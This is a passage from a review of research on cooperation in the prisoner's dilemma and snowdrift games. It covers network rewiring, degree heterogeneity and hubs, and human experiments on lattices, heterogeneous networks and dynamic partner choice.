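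Hubs play no part in the collapses in the model of Zschaler and colleagues, who used the average payoff of a strategy partly so that no successful individual could gather an unrealistic number of links. They expect star-like networks to stabilise the dynamics, and believe that wide information matters because it prevents such networks from forming. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not simulate star-like networks for comparison. Oscillations were smaller when players judged strategies only by the payoffs of players near the link, and grew as the radius increased. The model of Zimmermann and colleagues also combines rewiring with sudden collapses, but there a collapse can start with a single leader, which connects the collapses to inequality.

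### When well-connected players copy more often

Players with many neighbours can be at a disadvantage if the copying rule makes them revise their strategies more often. Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, compared three rules for deciding which of two neighbours may copy the other. The 1,000 players started on a random regular network with an average degree of 8 and played the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs. With probability w, an event concerned a link. If the randomly chosen link joined two defectors, one of them replaced it with a link to a random player. Otherwise a strategy could spread in one of three ways:

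- A random player compares itself with a random neighbour and may copy it, as in most models.
- A random player picks a random neighbour, and the neighbour may copy the player.
- One link is chosen at random, and chance decides which of its two ends may copy the other.

Without rewiring, the three rules gave the same level of cooperation. With rewiring, cooperators withstood the highest b under the first rule and the lowest under the second, with the third in between. At b = 1.05, cooperation under the second rule rose as w increased from zero but fell once rewiring became frequent.

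This happens because only defectors lose neighbours in this model, so cooperators end up with more. Suppose a cooperator has 12 neighbours and a defector has four, and each of these neighbours has eight neighbours. In each round, neighbours pick the cooperator 1.5 times on average and the defector 0.5 times. Under the usual rule, this gives the cooperator three times as many chances to be copied. When the roles are reversed, it has three times as many chances to copy somebody else.

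Takesue also ran simulations in which payoffs had no influence. Rewiring led to full cooperation under the usual rule, suppressed cooperation when the roles were reversed, and favoured neither strategy when the roles were random. The effect therefore comes from the difference in degree, not income. It resembles the weak-selection result of Meng and colleagues, in which unequal networks had a higher threshold when hubs revised their strategies most often. When the roles were reversed, only strong selection supported cooperation.

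This is a case in which the links that cooperators gain by rewiring work against them. But the networks in which cooperation failed did not have strongly unequal degrees. Under the reversed rule, degree inequality rose and fell with cooperation as w increased at b = 1.05, and it hardly developed at b = 1.3. Under all three rules, high cooperation and unequal degrees tended to appear together. The harm therefore comes from cooperators having more links, combined with a particular direction of copying. Takesue found similar differences between the rules on fixed unequal networks, so the harm does not require rewiring.

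Very frequent rewiring also lowered cooperation under the third rule, in which chance assigns the roles. Takesue suggests that defectors can then find new cooperators to exploit quickly enough to keep their advantage. This effect comes from letting only defectors search and does not depend on hubs.

### A wider spread of degrees in the snowdrift game

Two studies of the snowdrift game connect lower cooperation directly with a wider spread of degrees. In *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues found that small-world networks with randomly replaced links suppress cooperation over a wide range of payoffs, compared with a population in which everyone meets everyone. The payoffs at which one strategy took over depended mainly on the standard deviation of the degrees. The rewiring only constructs the network before the game starts, and players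 cannot change their partners afterward, so the result concerns fixed networks.

Zhong and Qiu (2011), in *Limitation of network inhomogeneity in improving cooperation in coevolutionary dynamics*, did let players choose partners. In their continuous snowdrift game, each player invests an amount x between 0 and 1. A player who invests x and meets one who invests y earns

B(x + y) − C(x),

where B is the benefit, which both receive in full, and C is the cost of the player's own investment. For most of the study they used B(x) = −1.4x² + 6x and C(x) = −1.6x² + 4.56x. On a fixed regular network, the 5,000 players then split into a group investing about 0.8 and a group investing about 0.01, with an average of 0.55. The formula gives these payoffs for the two levels:

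| | partner invests 0.8 | partner invests 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Player invests 0.8 | 3.39 | 1.32 |
| Player invests 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.07 |

A low investor does best with a generous partner, but two low investors earn almost nothing, which is the payoff order of a snowdrift game.

Players copied richer neighbours by proportional imitation, and occasional small mutations changed their investments. At regular intervals, players whose recent total income was below average had some chance of replacing links. Some were more likely to choose players who invested more, while the rest chose players with probability proportional to their wealth.

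Zhong and Qiu also tried a harsher pair of functions, B(x) = −1.5x² + 7x and C(x) = −x² + 8x. If players could invest only 0 or 1, these would give T = 5.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.5, the order of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The average investments were:

| | Fixed regular network | Everyone seeks rich partners | Everyone seeks generous partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift functions | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
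| Harsher functions | about 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Rewiring raised investment in every case. With the snowdrift functions, seeking generous partners produced a degree distribution like that of a random network, while seeking rich partners produced a wider, roughly exponential one. Across different mixtures of the two types, average investment fell in a straight line as the standard deviation of the degrees, σ, increased:

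average investment ≈ 1.068 − 0.043σ.

This is the closest any of these models comes to supporting the claim, since greater inequality goes with less cooperation while players keep rewiring. But the effect is small, and inequality came nowhere near cancelling the gain from rewiring. The exponential curve fitted to the widest distribution has a standard deviation of about 4.3, at which the line gives an investment of 0.88. For investment to fall to 0.55, its level on the fixed regular network, the standard deviation would have to be about 12, far more than the model produced.

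The comparison is also weak because Zhong and Qiu varied the inequality by changing which partners players looked for, and that choice can itself affect investment. Seeking generous partners rewards generosity directly, but seeking rich partners can reward low investment, because among generous neighbours a low investor earns 3.90 per link and a high investor only 3.39. Separating the two effects would require widening the spread of degrees without changing whom players prefer.

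Zhong and Qiu made one comparison of this kind by letting players rewire for a limited time and then freezing the links. All the players looked for generous partners and rewired slowly, so stopping later gave a wider spread of degrees. Investment on the frozen networks rose from 0.6 to 0.75 as the spread widened, then levelled off. But players who rewired for longer also had more time to find generous partners, so this result cannot be attributed to the degrees alone either.

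They attribute the ceiling of 0.75 to hubs that invest little. On a fixed network, such hubs can stay rich because their neighbours cannot leave. If players can rewire, neighbours who copy a low-investing hub become poor, since two low investors earn only 0.07 from each other. These neighbours then replace their links, and the hub loses income until it copies someone more generous.

Zhong and Qiu argue that a wider spread of degrees hurts cooperation during rewiring because clusters of generous players become unstable. Players with few neighbours tend to be poor, and poor players rewire. More players fall below the average in an exponential degree distribution than in the bell-shaped distribution of a random network, so more of them keep changing partners. Zhong and Qiu then imagine three equal groups that follow a high, a middle and a low investor. If only the low investor's followers leave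 and spread evenly over the three leaders, the groups end up in the ratio 4:4:1, and average investment rises. If the middle investor's followers leave too, the ratio is 5:2:2. If everyone leaves, it is 1:1:1, and the gain disappears.

This is a sketch, not a proof. In it, followers spread evenly, although players in the model prefer generous or rich partners. The estimate of how many players rewire is also too high. Zhong and Qiu use an exponential curve that drops at the same rate whatever the average degree, which puts 95% of players below the average when the average is 4. An exponential distribution with the correct mean puts about 63% below it, compared with about half for the other distribution.

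With these shares, the three-group example no longer predicts a decline. Suppose the leaders invest 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 at the start and rises to 0.7 after the low investor's followers have left. It stays there until two thirds of all followers are rewiring, so it does not change when that share rises from 50% to 63%. In the simulations, average investment did fluctuate more under the harsher functions when more players sought rich partners, which fits the idea of unstable clusters. Zhong and Qiu say only that such fluctuations "may be the reason" for the lower investment.

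## Do people cooperate more on heterogeneous networks?

In the simulations where hubs protect cooperation, players see what their neighbours earn and copy those who earn more. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment to test this on an unequal network. In Spain in December 2011, 1,229 people played over the internet, and the level of cooperation was the same on an unequal network as on a lattice.

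### The experiment with 1,229 players

The players were 17 or 18 years old and sat in computer rooms at 42 high schools in the region of Aragón. The researchers randomly placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a network with a power-law degree distribution (γ = 2.7), where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

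In each round, a player chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection, and the choice applied to every neighbour. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 10/7, or about 1.43. At this value of b, the earlier simulations with accumulated payoffs predict nearly full cooperation on Barabási-Albert (BA) networks and none on a lattice with four neighbours per player.

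The first part lasted 51 rounds, and the players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the second part, a control, the same students played 59 rounds, and the computer gave them new neighbours each round but kept each player's number of neighbours the same. Nobody knew in advance how many rounds there would be. If a player did not choose within 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, usually repeating the player's last move, but people made about 90% of the choices themselves. Players earned between €2.49 and €40.48.

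About 60% of the players cooperated at first. That share quickly dropped to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%, in almost the same way on both networks. The spread of individual behaviour was also statistically indistinguishable between the two. On each network, a few players cooperated in more than 70% of the rounds, a sizeable group cooperated in less than 20%, and most fell in between. In the control, cooperation was low from the start.

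Hubs cooperated about as often as other players. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw a possible decline in cooperation as degree rose from 2 to 4, mainly in the control, but no significant trend overall. The estimates for hubs are imprecise because the network had few hubs. With this power law, about 17 of the 604 players would have had ten or more neighbours.

### What the players responded to

The players' choices depended on their own last move and on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Straight lines fitted to the data give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

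| Network and player's last move | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Unequal network, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Unequal network, defected | 31% | 28% |

Players who had cooperated were more likely to continue when their neighbours cooperated too. Players who had defected did not respond this way, and on the lattice they became less likely to cooperate, as if they were taking advantage of generous neighbours. The largest difference in earnings that a player could see did not help predict the player's next move.

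The fitted lines nearly reproduce the overall result. If every player followed them, and neighbours cooperated as often as the population as a whole, cooperation would settle at about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the unequal network. The lines do not explain the slow decline to 30%, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

Under such a rule, a cooperating hub's high income gives it no special influence, because it counts as one neighbour among several. On the unequal network, a player with four neighbours is about three percentage points more likely to keep cooperating after a neighbouring hub switches to cooperation. The hub's switch does not make a defector any more likely to cooperate.

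Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) had predicted this outcome with a model in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*. They took the players' decision rule from a lattice experiment with 169 people in Madrid, described in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), and simulated 10,000 players who followed it, together with some who nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. The level of cooperation was the same on a lattice, an Erdős-Rényi network and a BA network, and in a population where everyone met everyone. It depended only on the mixture of player types, but the network did affect how earnings were distributed.

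### What the screen showed

Another difference between the experiment and the simulations matters for hubs. To keep players from guessing how many neighbours the others had, the computer divided each neighbour's total earnings by that neighbour's degree, multiplied by the viewer's own degree, and showed only the result.

Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate, and earns 84 points. One of its neighbours, a defector with two cooperating neighbours, earns 20. In a model with accumulated payoffs, the defector has good reason to copy the hub, which earns about four times as much. On the student's screen, the hub's earnings appeared as 84/16 × 2, or 10.5 points, about half of what the defector earned.

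The students therefore compared average payoffs. Simulations that use average payoffs also show little or no advantage for BA networks. Even students who always copied the highest earner they could see would have had no reason to follow a cooperating hub. The experiment is good evidence that unequal degrees alone do not raise cooperation, but much weaker evidence about how people would respond if they could see a neighbour's large total income.

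### Do people copy those who earn more?

Lattices provide a separate test because total and average payoffs lead to the same comparisons there. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, compared the 625 lattice players with the 169 people in Madrid and with 240 people who played in Germany in groups of 16. In all three experiments, cooperation started at 55–70% and fell to 15–35%.

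The researchers first checked whether players copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched what that person had done in the previous round, but about as many matched when the researchers randomly reassigned the players' positions on the lattice 1,000 times. With only two options, many matches occur by chance.

A second rule, in which the chance of copying a neighbour rises with the difference in earnings, seemed to fit the German data well. But a player's earnings depend on how many neighbours cooperate, so the effects of earnings and of neighbours' cooperation are hard to tell apart. Simulated players who followed moody conditional cooperation, which ignores earnings, produced much the same curve, whereas those who copied high earners did not reproduce moody conditional cooperation. Grujić and colleagues therefore consider moody conditional cooperation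 the rule most compatible with all three experiments.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated the two influences by varying what players could see. They had 144 people play for 50 rounds in groups of 16, with each group on a 4 × 4 lattice. Eighty players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to 30–40% in both treatments.

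The two groups nevertheless behaved differently. When a neighbour who had made the opposite choice earned much more, players who could see this were more likely to switch. The effect grew with the difference in earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people do imitate more successful neighbours, but add that players may simply have reacted emotionally to inequality.

Seeing earnings did not help cooperation in that experiment, and it lowered cooperation slightly in a statistical model of individual choices. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, so anyone who copied a high earner usually copied a defector. On a network where the hubs cooperate and earn a lot, the same tendency might favour cooperation. The 2020 result therefore restores some support for the idea that people copy high earners, which the hub mechanism needs, but only on a lattice, where everyone has the same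 number of neighbours.

The 2012 data do not establish that people follow moody conditional cooperation, because other rules can also explain the results. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data with players who weigh their own gain against conforming to others. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) proposes a learning process.

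### Small networks, short sessions and low stakes

A population of 604 is in principle large enough for the hub effect, since Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found it in simulated populations of about 100. The number of players also doesn't seem to change how people choose, since Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of 16 and in a group of 625.

The small size of the hubs is a more serious problem. The power law used in 2012, cut off at 16 neighbours, gives an average degree of about 3.2 and η of about 1.5. An Erdős-Rényi network with the same average degree has η of 1.3. In a BA network of 604 players with an average degree of 4, the largest hub would have roughly 50 neighbours, three times as many as the best-connected student had. The 2012 network was only a little more heterogeneous than a random one, although Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call it highly heterogeneous.

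The sessions were also short compared with simulations, which often run for 10,000 generations. In the earlier two-hub example, the defecting hub takes about 36 rounds just to switch to cooperation. Cooperation in simulations often falls before it recovers, so a simulation stopped after 51 rounds might also show a decline. But cooperation in the experiment showed no sign of recovering and was still declining slowly. If people respond to their neighbours' choices and ignore their earnings, more rounds would not help hubs promote cooperation.

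The stakes were low in the experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts, where a point was worth €0.02 and cooperating cost a player one point per neighbour. A player with four neighbours paid €0.08 to cooperate in one round, or €4 to cooperate for the whole session. Most players still defected most of the time. Higher stakes would raise both the cost of cooperating and the benefit to others, so it is not obvious whether they would make cooperation more or less common.

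The ratio of benefit to cost may matter more. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists low ratios among the possible reasons why experiments and models disagree. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs equivalent to b/c = 5, which exceeds the threshold of 4 that the rule b/c > k sets for a regular network of degree 4. Earlier experiments had led them to expect 45% to 60% cooperation at this ratio, but they observed less. By their method of converting payoffs, the 2012 game had a ratio of 5.7, which also exceeds the average degree of both networks. Much higher benefits might still make a difference, and Grujić and colleagues acknowledge that experiments should test them.

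The 2012 experiment was also limited because it ran only once on each network and the control always came second, when players already had experience of the game. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed an experiment without the second problem. Fifteen groups played on a fixed lattice, and players in ten other groups got new neighbours after each round, with 400 players in total. Fixed neighbours did not lead to significantly more cooperation.

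Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found no significant effect of the network on cooperation. In each public goods game, 24 people played on one of five networks, which ranged from separate, fully linked groups to a random regular network. The networks differed mainly in how closely a player's neighbours were linked to one another, so the result is evidence about clustering.

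### When people choose their partners

Cooperation lasts longer when players can change their neighbours often. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested two rates of change in groups of about 20 people. The computer picked partners at random and offered players the chance to make or break links with them. Cooperation stayed high when these chances were frequent, but less frequent chances did not raise it significantly. Players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

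In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) let players choose their partners. They ran 94 online games of 12 rounds, each with 24 people who started with five partners. A cooperator earned 4 points from another cooperator and lost 1 to a defector. A defector earned 7 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. Either player could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one. Games differed in how often players could change links (every one, three or six rounds) and how many changes they could make each time (one, three or five).

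Cooperation declined steadily when players could not change partners. When they could make changes every round or every three rounds, it stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. One change every three rounds was enough to increase cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes added progressively less. The effect was small when players could make changes only after the sixth round. In every case, cooperation collapsed near the end, when keeping a partner no longer had much value.

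Hubs cannot explain this increase, because the players mostly used their freedom to add links. When they could make three or five changes per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. Nobody in a group of 24 can have more than 23 partners, so if the average degree is 20, η cannot exceed 1.15. Cooperation was therefore very high on networks whose degrees were almost equal.

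Cooperators also did not mainly punish defectors by dropping them. Only 10% of the changes removed a link, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. The payoffs encouraged this, since gaining a cooperating partner was worth 4 points, while dropping a defector saved only 1.

Wang, Suri and Watts then increased the penalty for contact with defectors. A cooperator now lost 5 points to a defector, and two defectors lost 1 each. Removals rose to 22% of all changes, and in seven of nine games cooperation exceeded 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. The networks became even denser in the early rounds, so again cooperation did not depend on a few well-connected players. One weakness of these experiments is that the 94 games involved only 108 people, who played about 21 games each on average. The researchers allowed for this in their statistical model.

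The gain over fixed networks is smaller when a computer suggests changes of partner. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups began with 69.5% cooperation. By the 15th round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% on fixed networks and to 57.0% when the computer recommended link changes at random.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether cooperation falls when links change very quickly. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports on 1,529 people in 90 networks, where cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed slowly, players kept many partners, including defectors. When links changed quickly, defectors reattached to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them, and cooperators began to defect in response. Wang, Suri and Watts saw no such decline,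 even when players could change their links to all 23 others in every round. Their design required both players to agree to a new link, which may have made it harder for defectors to return.

Changing partners may also weaken the imitation that cooperating hubs depend on. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, both cooperation and defection spread from person to person on relatively fixed networks, but only defection spread on networks that changed more. Players on the changing networks were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, so a cooperating hub's example would have had little influence.

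Players' dispositions can matter as well. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified people as selfish or prosocial, then placed them in groups that were all selfish, all prosocial or half of each. They argue that networks that change over time help cooperation because prosocial people attract and keep more cooperative partners.

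Moving promotes cooperation less effectively than choosing partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty sites and found no noticeable gain in cooperation. This agrees with the simulations in which migrants did worse than rewirers. Clusters of cooperators formed in the experiment but broke up within a few rounds, as the cooperators at their edges stopped tolerating defectors.
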